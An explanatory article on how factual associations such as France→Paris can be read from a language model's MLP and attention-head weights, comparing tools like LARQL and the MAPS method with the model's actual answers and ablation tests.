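# Reading a language model's knowledge without prompting it, and why stored facts and generated answers differ

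## Reading a model and asking it: the basic distinctions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Training on large amounts of text also gives it factual associations, such as the one between France and Paris. These must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input, because nothing else carries over from training. People usually find out which facts a model has learned by asking it questions. Researchers have also built procedures that look for the facts inside the model, and what they find does not always match the model's answers.

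We can check whether a model knows the capital of France in three ways. First, we can search its weights for a link from "France" to "Paris". The open-source tool *LARQL* does this for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, and lists "capital → Paris" without running the model on any sentence. Second, we can run the model on a text that contains the word "France" and inspect the hidden state at that word, which is the vector the model computes at one position and one layer for that text. Third, we can ask the model by giving it the words "The capital of France is" and seeing what comes next. A *lookup* is any procedure that reports a fact from weights or hidden states without having the model generate the answer, so only the first two methods are lookups.

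Auditors want lookups because a model's answers can leave out things it has learned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors used internal states to recover secrets that the model did not state. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) lists more everyday uses for developers, such as deciding when a model needs outside documents and finding gaps that further training could fill. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) gives a further reason to read weights without any prompt: anyone who studies a component only on chosen inputs may overlook what it does on others.

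### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the computation starts from those vectors: five of them for "The capital of France is", if each word is a single token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds two updates to the vector x at every position:

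new x = old x + a + m

The layer's attention heads produce the update a, and its feed-forward part, the MLP, produces m. The running total is the hidden state.

Only attention heads move information between positions. At "is" in "The capital of France is", a head computes a weight for every position so far, averages the hidden states at those positions using the weights, and multiplies the result by its own matrix. Each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "France" can contain information from "The capital of" but not from "is".

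An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with two vectors, a key k and a value v. The neuron compares the incoming hidden state with k and turns the match into a number n, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's number:

m = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

For this reason, many researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories. A layer takes in a pattern that represents France and outputs a vector that makes certain words more likely.

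After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by its output matrix to get a score s for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s) for each token by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens. A selection rule then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the model repeats the computation with that token appended. The selection rule affects what a model appears to know. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that picking one token at a time can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to the complete right answer.

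A researcher can also apply the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the computation. This is called *vocabulary projection*, and it shows which tokens the vector promotes. The method is reasonable because all updates are added into one sum, which the output matrix eventually converts into scores. The result is approximate, especially in early layers, because later layers have yet to transform the vector.

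### Three steps of factual recall

To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to combine the subject (France) with the relation (capital of). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced where this happens in two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, using about 1,200 statements for each that the model completed correctly. Their main technique, attention knockout, stops the last position from drawing on chosen earlier positions over a window of layers and measures how far the probability of the predicted answer falls. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. So the last position receives the relation first and the subject afterwards.

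By then the subject's hidden state has changed a good deal. Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and measured what share of its top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rises through the layers to nearly half. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position, the share fell by about 88%, while switching off the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. This is the *enrichment* step, which early MLP layers mainly carry out.

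Once the relation has reached the last position, attention heads in the upper layers *extract* the attribute that the prompt calls for. In 68% of GPT-2's cases, at least one attention update to the last position had the answer as its top token. In the projection of the subject's own state, however, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so someone who reads only the top tokens at "France" may find many related to France but not "Paris". The extracting heads also store some knowledge themselves. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head already contained the mapping from subject to answer, so a search confined to MLP layers would miss part of what the model uses to recall facts.

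Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order in four newer models by copying hidden states from one prompt's run into another's. When the model is processing a request for the capital of France, giving the last position its state from a request for the *language* of France switches the output to "French" from the early or middle layers onward. Using the state from a request for the capital of *Japan* switches the output to "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. The model already represents the country before then, at the country's own position. Copying the state at that position changed the answer in 90–100% of early-layer trials, at depths where copying the last position's state did so in about 2%. Information can thus be present and readable in a hidden state well before it affects the next word.

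The order of the steps has held up better than the claims about where each one happens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the account as the canonical picture but lists refinements, including that several mechanisms add their contributions together. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and found that a typical fact needed several layers, with gaps between them in a third of cases. For 80% of facts, a different and deeper set of layers could do the same job when the researchers forced the computation through it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that location also depends on architecture, with factual associations concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-type models but more in attention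 in Qwen-based ones. Geva and colleagues kept only correct completions, so their account describes successful recall and leaves open which step breaks down when recall fails.

### How much text a method needs

Methods differ in how much the model has to process before they return a result. They range from reading the weights without any text to simply asking the model questions, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) does.

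| Text given to the model | Example | What the method returns | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Whether a head maps "France" to "Paris" | Elhelo and Geva |
| Neutral text with the entity's name | "This document describes France" | An estimate of how well the model will answer questions about France | Gottesman and Geva |
| Question with candidate answers | "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", then with "London" | A score for each candidate | Gekhman and colleagues |
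| Question alone | "What is the capital of France?" | The model's own answer | Calderon and colleagues |

To read a head without input, Elhelo and Geva multiply three matrices from the weights: the embedding matrix, the head's own matrix and the output matrix. The product contains one score for every pair of tokens. If "Paris" is among the highest scores in the row for "France", the head promotes Paris when it draws on France. The model never runs, though the researchers do bring something to the table, namely a list of country-capital pairs to check. (They also have a variant that starts from the tokens a head affects most and needs no such list.)

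Gottesman and Geva's method averages the hidden states at the last token of the entity's name, taken from three layers about three quarters of the way up the model, and feeds the result to a *probe*, a small classifier or predictor trained on hidden states. The probe's predictions correlate at 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. This helps spot weak areas, but the probe gives one score for France as a whole, which doesn't show whether the model knows the capital.

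Gekhman and colleagues also use a probe, which they apply to hidden states from a question together with a proposed answer. They measure *internal knowledge* by how reliably the probe scores correct answers above wrong ones. If the model never generates "Paris", the experimenters have to supply it, so the score measures something closer to recognising an answer than to producing one. Calderon and colleagues rely on behaviour alone, partly because the weights of many leading commercial models are not public.

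Only the top row of the table is free of prompts. The word "internal" is easy to misread here, because a hidden state exists only once the model processes some text, and it depends on that text. For example, the state at "France" can carry a trace of "capital" in "The capital of France is", but not in "This document describes France". Findings about hidden states therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Weight reading avoids this by applying the head's matrix to the bare embedding of "France", but in actual use the head receives a state that earlier layers have enriched. Elhelo and Geva therefore also compared their readings with what the heads do when the model runs.

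### False lookups and missed facts

A *false lookup* is a reported association that no prompt brings out and no causal test supports. Suppose a tool lists "capital → Lyon" for France, but no prompt makes the model answer Lyon, and *ablation*, switching off the component where the tool found the link, changes none of the model's answers. The tool has then found a pattern in the model's numbers that plays no part in its answers about France. A *missed fact* is the opposite error, in which the model answers correctly but the lookup does not report the fact.

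Reading facts from a model's hidden states with a linear function can miss many that the model states correctly when prompted. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, for many relations, a linear function can approximate how the model gets from the subject's hidden state to the answer. But for the chief executives of companies, none of the linear methods agreed with the model in more than 6% of cases, even though GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies when prompted.

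It is harder to show that a lookup is false, because it may correctly report a fact that the model has stored but fails to retrieve. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on statements about the capitals of fictional countries. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the tested facts, but completed "- Capital of X:" correctly for none. A researcher who checked lookups only against the list form would have rejected every correct lookup as false.

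The requirement is therefore that *no* request bring the association out, which nobody can verify completely because there is always another wording to try. Causal tests matter for that reason. If switching off the component removes the answer in some context, the association is real, even if many other requests fail to bring it out. A successful probe is not a causal test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes, among the field's difficulties, that probes detect correlations in hidden states rather than causes.

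The two errors also trade off against each other. Elhelo and Geva count a country-capital pair as present if the capital is among the head's top 10 tokens, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A stricter cut-off would admit fewer false lookups but miss more facts, so readers need to know the cut-off to interpret an error rate.

### What the model would answer and what is true

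A lookup is correct if it reports what the model has stored, whether or not that is true. If the training text consistently gave Lyon as the capital of France, the correct reading would be Lyon, and a tool that returned Paris would be wrong. The experiments of Jang and colleagues are a clear example because the countries in them are invented, so there is no outside truth for a reading to match. In one condition, they paired every country with another country's capital.

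Published scores differ in which of the two standards they use. The work on linear decoding measures agreement with the model's output, right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues measure against the world, with correct answers from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if the model can reproduce it correctly in a context like its training text. A model that has firmly learned a false capital therefore counts as not having encoded the fact, just like a model that has learned nothing about the country. That is sensible for measuring how reliable a model is, but an auditor looking for false beliefs needs the other standard.

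Some facts also change over time. France has had many presidents, and the training text names many of them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts that specify a year in four open-weight models. It found that the year influences the answer both through the subject's hidden state and directly at the last position, and it describes recall as a selection among competing facts. A search of the weights that lists several presidents for France may therefore be an accurate reading of the model, even though any one prompt brings out only one.

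## Associations read from MLP weights

Researchers looking for a link from "France" to "Paris" in a model's weights usually start with the MLP layers, because each neuron there has input weights and output weights that they can read separately. If a neuron responds to France and adds a vector that promotes "Paris", it looks like a stored association. Reading the output weights works reasonably well without running any text through the model. The input weights are harder to interpret this way, because in actual use the neuron receives a hidden state that earlier parts of the model have already processed.

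### Keys and values

In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron's match is the dot product of its key k with the hidden state x: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. An activation function f turns the match into the number that multiplies the value v, so the layer's output is (leaving out the constants that some models add):

m = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + f(k₃·x)v₃ + …

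The function f silences neurons that match poorly. The simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed the key-value reading of this formula in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that most activated each one. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as the passages all ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as the passages all being about television shows.

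The researchers applied vocabulary projection to the values and compared each value's top token with the word following the passage that most strongly activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to about 3.5% in later layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random tokens, though it is still low for reading facts from individual neurons. One reason is that a layer adds up the outputs of many active neurons. In at least about 68% of the examples, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron.

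*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) works out how one neuron changes the token probabilities. A neuron with activation n and value vector v adds nv to the hidden state, which adds n(e·v) to the score of a token whose row in the output matrix is e. Softmax exponentiates scores, so (ignoring the model's final normalisation) the neuron multiplies that token's share by exp(n(e·v)) before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If e·v = 2, the factor is about 7.4 when n = 1. When n = −1 it is about 0.14, so the neuron pushes down a token that its value vector seems to promote. In a causal test, turning up ten value vectors that promote harmless language made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic, so the projections predict what these vectors do to the output.

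Neither paper used the weights alone to find out what a key responds to. Geva, Schuster and colleagues ran the model on its training text and looked at which passages activated the neuron. A lookup that uses no text needs a substitute for those passages, usually the bare embedding of a name.

### Gated layers have a second factor

Most current open models use a *gated* MLP, in which each neuron has three vectors. These are a gate g, a second input vector u (often called the "up" vector) and an output vector v (the "down" vector):

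m = f(g₁·x)(u₁·x)v₁ + f(g₂·x)(u₂·x)v₂ + …

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, while the factor u·x scales its output and can reverse its sign. If u·x is negative, a neuron with a strong gate match lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its projection. Two vectors therefore replace the single "key" of the older papers, and searching with the gate alone doesn't show whether the neuron will promote or suppress its top token. The documentation for *LARQL* lists Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi models as gated, with GPT-2 as the ungated exception.

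### Extending the projection to all weights

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that vocabulary projection can interpret every weight in a transformer. Output vectors are the easy case, since the model itself eventually applies the output matrix to them. It never does this with a key. But a dot product comes out the same in any coordinates, provided we convert both vectors properly. Let E be a matrix with one column per token, so that xE is the list of token scores for the hidden state x. E has many more columns than rows, so there is normally a matrix E′ that converts the scores back, with EE′ equal to the identity matrix. Then

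x·k = (xE)·(E′k)

The left side is the neuron's match as the model computes it. The right side is the same match expressed over the vocabulary, and the largest entries of E′k correspond to the tokens the neuron responds to most. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of E in place of E′, which makes the identity approximate. The same conversion turns an attention head's matrices into tables of token pairs, which Elhelo and Geva use in their head lookups.

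Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2. The researchers projected each neuron's key and value onto the vocabulary and measured how many of their top tokens coincided. True pairs shared more tokens than pairs shuffled within the same layer, which suggests that the projections are not arbitrary. The researchers also compared separately trained BERT models with a common vocabulary, and found that corresponding layers matched after projection but not in the models' raw coordinates. They then fine-tuned one model to classify film reviews and used the vocabulary to translate the classifier's weights into a second model that had never trained on that task. This produced a classifier with no further training.

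These results are good evidence that projected weights aren't just noise, but none of them measures how often a particular fact can be read correctly. The overlap between keys and values could come from neurons that respond to a topic, such as France, and promote the same topic. Such a neuron has readable weights on both sides but doesn't link a country to its capital.

### A lookup in Gemma 3 4B, step by step

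*LARQL*, a 2026 tool by the developer Chris Hay, applies this approach to whole models. It reorganises the weights into a *vindex* (short for vector index), which users can search with database-like commands. Hay treats entities as the nodes of a graph and neurons as its edges. Gemma 3 4B has about 348,000 neurons, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers.

The command for looking up an entity is DESCRIBE. *Mechanistic interpretability*, a set of unofficial notes on the tool, breaks `DESCRIBE "France"` into these steps:

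1. Convert "France" into its token and take that token's row from the embedding matrix, a vector of 2,560 numbers.
2. In each layer from 14 to 27, compute the dot product of this vector with all 10,240 gate vectors.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest scores in each layer.
4. Retrieve the top token of each neuron's output vector, which the tool has already projected onto the vocabulary.
5. Attach a relation label, such as "capital", if the neuron has one.
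6. Merge neurons that share a top token, and report the highest score with its layer.

The search therefore scores 143,360 neurons and keeps at most 140. It drops a neuron ranked eleventh in its layer no matter how important that neuron may be in a real prompt, so it can miss facts. Users can extend the search to all layers, but they then have more candidates to check.

The neuron behind "capital → Paris" contains only vectors, not the relation name. *LARQL* keeps relation names in two files, one with relation types discovered by clustering and one with "probe-confirmed" labels for individual neurons. The project's README does not explain what the probe tests. Divinci-AI's *Gemma 4 e2b — LarQL Vindex v0.2*, an index of a newer Gemma model, includes clusters of gate vectors and a file of matches to Wikidata relations, which gives a partial idea of how the first file is made.

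Few neurons have a confirmed relation label. *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a written summary of a video by Hay, reports 1,785 for Gemma 3, or about 0.5% of all neurons. Even if all of them were in layers 14 to 27, they would make up little more than 1% of the neurons that DESCRIBE searches by default. The most common label is "manufacturer", with 76 neurons, followed by "league" with 60. All four associations in the README's France example are marked "(probe)", so the example is probably much tidier than a typical result. For an unlabelled neuron, the user sees "France" and "Spain" and has to guess the relation.

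A label can also be too specific. *LLMs Are Databases* mentions a neuron in layer 26 that responds to Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain. It has only one output vector, so it promotes the same things for Italy as for Spain, though the strength can differ. It cannot supply a different capital for each country without help from other components. Hay seems to accept this. The summary quotes him as saying, "One feature [neuron] can't tell you what the capital of France is." In his account, that takes all 34 layers working with attention.

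### Why 1436.9 is not a probability

The README and the unofficial notes both show results for France, and the scores differ:

| Association | README | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| capital → Paris | 1436.9, layer 27 | 9.2, layer 27 |
| language → French | 35.2, layer 24 | 14.7, layer 23 |
| continent → Europe | 14.4, layer 25 | 14.4, layer 25 |
| borders → Spain | 13.3, layer 18 | 13.3, layer 18, no relation label |

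The README does not define its score. If it is the dot product that the notes describe, it has no upper limit and grows with the length of both vectors. Doubling every number in the embedding of "France" would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged. A long gate vector gets high scores from any embedding that points in roughly the same direction, and gate vectors may be longer in some layers than in others. So although the score for France's capital (1436.9) is 41 times the score for its language (35.2), that ratio does not measure the model's relative confidence in the two facts.

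A probability also depends on the alternatives. When the full model assigns 97.91% to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", all other tokens share the remaining 2.09%. The DESCRIBE score involves no such competition, so a second neuron with "Lyon" as its top token would not change the score for Paris. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the neuron promotes Paris, which depends on its output vector and, in a gated layer, on the second factor too.

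The table also gives a practical reason for caution. Europe and Spain each have the same score in both columns, but Paris's two scores differ by a factor of about 156, and the lower one, 9.2, would place it last of the four. Neither document explains the change. A user who set a cut-off at 10 would find the capital with one version of the output and miss it with the other.

### DESCRIBE, WALK and INFER

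Two other commands take a whole prompt instead of a name. They look similar in use but differ in what they compare with the gate vectors:

| Command | Vector compared with the gates | Attention | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DESCRIBE | Embedding of the entity's name | No | Associations with scores |
| WALK | Embedding of the prompt's last token | No | Best-matching neurons in each layer |
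| INFER | Hidden state at each layer during a full run | Yes | Probabilities for the next token |

The entry for WALK follows the unofficial notes, in which WALK matches neurons to the last token of a prompt without using attention. If so, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" would give exactly the same neurons, because both end in "is" and nothing from the earlier words can reach that token. The README supports the part about attention, since the smallest type of index allows WALK but not a full run. WALK can show which neurons match a token, but its output for a sentence should not be taken as a reading of the whole sentence.

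INFER runs the model and can use the same kind of gate search inside each MLP layer, computing only the best-matching neurons. In the README's benchmark, this took 517 milliseconds, against 535 for the full calculation. DESCRIBE gives the gates the same bare embedding at every layer, while INFER gives them the state that attention and all the earlier layers have produced. This difference in input, rather than the search itself, separates DESCRIBE from the model's answer.

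The developers tested INFER's underlying computation by comparing how well it and standard implementations predict the same text. The comparison exposed three errors in how the tool loaded model settings. After the developers fixed them, INFER's results differed from the standard ones by less than 0.01% for all four model families they checked, which establishes that *LARQL* can run these models faithfully. For DESCRIBE, the README gives the France example, where the top result agrees with INFER. It reports no agreement rate over a larger set of facts, so a user cannot tell how many of the listed associations the model would also produce as answers.

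### Two neurons that give two answers

A plain ReLU layer with two neurons and two-dimensional hidden states is enough to show how the bare embedding and the prompted state can give different cities the highest score. Neuron A has gate (1, 0) and adds 2 to the score of Paris for each unit of activation. Neuron B has gate (−1, 2) and adds 3 to the score of Lyon per unit.

Let the bare embedding of "France" be (1, 0). Neuron A's match is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. Neuron B's match is −1×1 + 2×0 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Paris scores 2 and Lyon scores 0, so the lookup returns Paris.

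Now suppose a prompt changes the state to (1, 1) because attention adds information from the surrounding words to the second coordinate. Neuron A's match is still 1, so Paris still gets 2. Neuron B's match is now −1×1 + 2×1 = 1, so Lyon gets 3, the higher score. If these were the only two tokens and nothing else affected their scores, softmax would give Lyon a probability of about 73%.

The lookup is correct about neuron A but omits neuron B, which the embedding alone does not activate. Whether "Paris" counts as a false lookup depends on the other prompts. If one of them leaves the state near (1, 0), the model answers "Paris" to that prompt, and the weights contain both associations.

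The outcome changes again if the layer is gated and neuron A's second input vector, u, is (1, −2). For the bare embedding, u·x is 1 and Paris still gets 2. For the prompted state, u·x is 1 − 2 = −1, so neuron A subtracts 2 from Paris, although its gate match has not changed. A search that ranks neurons by their gates would list "Paris" with the same score in both cases.

### What the bare embedding leaves out

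The largest omission is attention. *LARQL*'s own TRACE command shows how much can depend on it. The command runs the model on "The capital of France is", projects the hidden state after each layer onto the vocabulary, and separates what attention and the MLP add to the score of "Paris":

| Layer | Rank of "Paris" | Probability | Added by attention | Added by MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 50 | 0.2% | +22.2 | +34.4 |
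| 23 | 10 | 2.4% | −16.9 | +55.9 |
| 24 | 1 | 71.4% | +105.7 | +24.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 99.7% | +4.3 | +94.4 |
| 26 | 1 | 99.9% | +83.1 | +18.7 |

Paris first reaches the top in layer 24, where attention adds more than four times as much as the MLP. Over the five layers, the two add similar amounts, 198.4 from attention and 227.8 from the MLPs. This does not show that attention stores the fact, because a head can either copy information that early MLP layers wrote at the word "France" or apply a mapping stored in its own weights, and the trace does not distinguish the two. In either case, a search through MLP gates cannot account for what happens at layer 24.

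The README's headline result is the "capital → Paris" neuron that DESCRIBE finds in layer 27. In the trace, however, the projected probability of Paris is already 99.9% by the end of layer 26, so in this prompt the neuron could reinforce the answer but did not make it the top prediction. It may matter more in other prompts. Testing this would require switching the neuron off and seeing which answers change. Even if some do, the model may not store the fact in that neuron.

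DESCRIBE also skips the enrichment that early layers carry out at the subject, because its default search starts at layer 14 with a vector that hasn't passed through any earlier layers. Hay's method for adding facts doesn't have this limitation. According to *LLMs Are Databases*, to make Poseidon the capital of Atlantis, the tool runs a suitable prompt, records the hidden state at layer 26 and builds the new neuron's gate from it, so the gate matches what the model will compute when someone asks.

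In the README's demonstration of such an edit, the model completes "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the first piece of "Poseidon", at 56.91%. Paris is still the top answer for France, but at 67.34%, compared with 97.91% in the README's example without the edit. The new neuron may be responding to capital questions in general, although the two examples could also differ in other settings. A successful edit proves that MLP weights can supply a fact on request, but not that DESCRIBE finds the weights that supply the facts the model learned in training.

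"Pose" also illustrates the problem of names with several tokens. An output vector promotes single tokens, so the lookup may return a fragment that fits many names. On the input side, the embedding matrix has no row for a name such as "John Coyle", only rows for its pieces. When the model runs, early layers combine the pieces into a representation of one person. Adding or averaging the pieces' embeddings would not reproduce this, because most people called John have nothing to do with John Coyle.

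The procedure in the unofficial notes multiplies gate vectors by the raw embedding without normalising it, which causes a subtler error. Before a hidden state enters an MLP, current models rescale it to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Omitting the rescaling doesn't affect the ranking within a layer, since it changes all scores by the same factor, but omitting the learned weights can, because they strengthen some coordinates and weaken others.

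A later layer can also suppress an answer that an earlier layer promoted. If a later neuron in the two-city example subtracted 2 from Lyon's score, Paris would win by 2 to 1 even for the prompted state. In the README's figures for France, the projected probability of Paris is 99.9% after layer 26, but the model's final probability is 97.91%, so the remaining seven layers seem to have lowered it slightly.

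### Rounded weights and borrowed labels

Some lookups go wrong because the index is a poor copy of the model. The *LARQL* README warns that DESCRIBE and WALK give noisy results for GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model with four-bit weights, and recommends INFER for accurate answers. It attributes the noise to the low precision of the weights. Four bits allow only 16 different values, apart from a scale that neighbouring weights share. A full run probably suffers less because it sums over many neurons, so some rounding errors cancel out. A lookup ranks neurons individually, so a small error can move one into or out of the top ten. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer also has many separate MLPs, called experts (128 in GPT-OSS-120B), and a router picks a few for each token based on the hidden state. A search with the bare embedding can therefore turn up neurons in experts that would never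 run for the prompt.

The labels in Divinci-AI's index of Gemma 4 are unreliable. Divinci-AI could not obtain Gemma's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens and numbers them, so it used the one from Qwen 2.5, where the same numbers stand for different words. For example, a lookup for Paris returned the Korean word for Seoul as one of its top results, with a score of 18.1, from a neuron in layer 27. The neuron's top token in Gemma may have nothing to do with Seoul, so this result is weak evidence of a neuron for capital cities. If the service also used the Qwen tokenizer to find the embedding of "Paris", it searched with the wrong vector as well.

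Divinci-AI then deleted this neuron to test the index's editing function. The Korean word disappeared from the results for Paris, another token took its place with a score of 9.4, and the developers marked the test as passed. The before-and-after figures cover only the lookup's output. They confirm that the deletion reached the index, but the neuron would have disappeared from the list even if the model had never used it to answer anything.

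## Relations read from attention-head weights

*LARQL* does not come with a measured rate of agreement between its lookups and the model's answers. Elhelo and Geva tested the attention-head readings from their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), by comparing them with what the heads output when the model runs and by removing the heads to see which answers the model lost. MAPS does well on both tests for some relations, including country to capital, and poorly for others. However, good results for countries in general don't show how reliable the reading is for a particular country, such as France.

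### From one head to a table of token pairs

An attention head's query and key matrices determine how much it attends to each position, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on from that position. MAPS uses only the value and output matrices, multiplied together into one matrix, W_VO.

Suppose a head gives weight α to the position of "France", and the state there is simply the embedding e of that token. The head's output is then α times eW_VO. Multiplying this by the model's output matrix U gives token scores, so (ignoring the final normalisation) the head changes the score of "Paris" by

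α · (e W_VO u)

where u is the column of U for "Paris". Only α depends on the prompt. The part in brackets is a fixed number, which we can compute for every pair of tokens at once:

M = E W_VO U

E is the embedding matrix, so M has one row for each token that the head might attend to. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so M has roughly 17 billion entries per head. Checking a list of countries requires only the rows for those countries.

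As with DESCRIBE, a bare embedding poorly approximates the state a head actually receives. Elhelo and Geva partly correct for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by W_VO. They do this for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave better results without it. The formula also omits the constants that some models add inside attention heads.

### Scoring a relation

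MAPS uses ranks instead of raw scores. Given a list of known pairs for a relation, the relation score is

score = (pairs whose target is among the top k tokens in the source's row) ÷ (all pairs in the list)

Here is an invented head with five pairs:

| Country | Capital | Rank of the capital in the country's row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | Paris | 1 |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 9 |
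| Chile | Santiago | 18 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 300 |

With k = 10, three of the five capitals count and the score is 0.6. With k = 25, Santiago counts too and the score is 0.8. Elhelo and Geva usually use k = 25 for Llama 3.1 and k = 10 for the other models. They list thirteen tokens for "water" in Llama 3.1, some of them in other languages, and five in GPT-2. For relations that just copy a word, they lower k to 3 for Llama 3.1 and 1 for the others.

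They count a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. For Llama's list of 45 countries, that means seven capitals. This threshold is low, so they tested it on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 trained heads.

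A head is therefore unlikely to pass by chance, but a trained head could also pass by promoting anything associated with a country, as long as the capital is in its top ten. Some heads do promote words by general association. For example, one in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber", "Kenobi", "droid" and "Skywalker", which are all on the same topic but don't all have the same relation to "Jedi".

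### Comparing the scores with the heads' outputs

For the first test, the researchers ran each model on short neutral prompts such as "This is a document about France". They took each head's output at "France", projected it onto the vocabulary and checked whether "Paris" was in the top k. Repeating this for the whole list gives every head a second score, this time from behaviour. They then measured how well the two scores correlate across heads, once with each head forced to attend only to the name and once with normal attention to the whole prompt. The results for Llama 3.1 8B vary a good deal by relation:

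| Relation | Example | Best head's score from weights | Correlation, name only | Correlation, full context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | Chile, Santiago | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | Denmark, Danish | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | bend, d | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product by company | Xbox, Microsoft | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | farmer, farm | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

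The results in the last two rows may be weak partly because Llama's heads hardly implement these relations. The best head for workplaces gets about 5 of 48 pairs, which is below the threshold, leaving little for the scores to correlate with. In GPT-2 xl, the best heads reach 0.65 for products and 0.31 for workplaces, and the name-only correlations are 0.96 and 0.88. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's heads do even worse at homophones (best score 0.08), yet the correlation there is 0.85.

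The drop from 0.67 to 0.36 for last letters has a different cause. In a full prompt, the head's output also includes what it takes from other positions. Elhelo and Geva conclude that some heads switch operation depending on the context. They describe a head in GPT-2 small whose weights give it a score of 0.88 for copying names. When they ran it on "This is a document about" followed by a name, it scored 0.23. On a prompt that first repeated two other names as examples, it scored 0.92. The weights are the same in both prompts, but the head can give the name a different share of its attention. M shows what a head does if it attends to a token, and this head evidently doesn't always attend to the name.

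### Removing the heads

A head could promote capitals without the model relying on it, so the researchers ran a second test. They ranked heads by their relation scores, set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at the last position of the prompt, and had the model complete "The capital of France is" and the same sentence for other countries.

In Pythia 12B, removing 75 of the 1,440 heads reduced accuracy at naming a country's capital from 0.97 to 0.00, while removing 75 random heads left it at 0.95. Accuracy on two control tasks, chosen because they share few heads with the capitals task, was 0.89 before the removal and 0.90 after. So the model needs something in these 75 heads to name capitals, and removing them damages that ability specifically. MAPS would label only 31 heads in Pythia 12B for capitals, the number that pass its 15% threshold, so the 75 removed heads include some with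 lower scores.

Results were weaker in the Llama models:

| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Product by company | 12 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
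| Llama 3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

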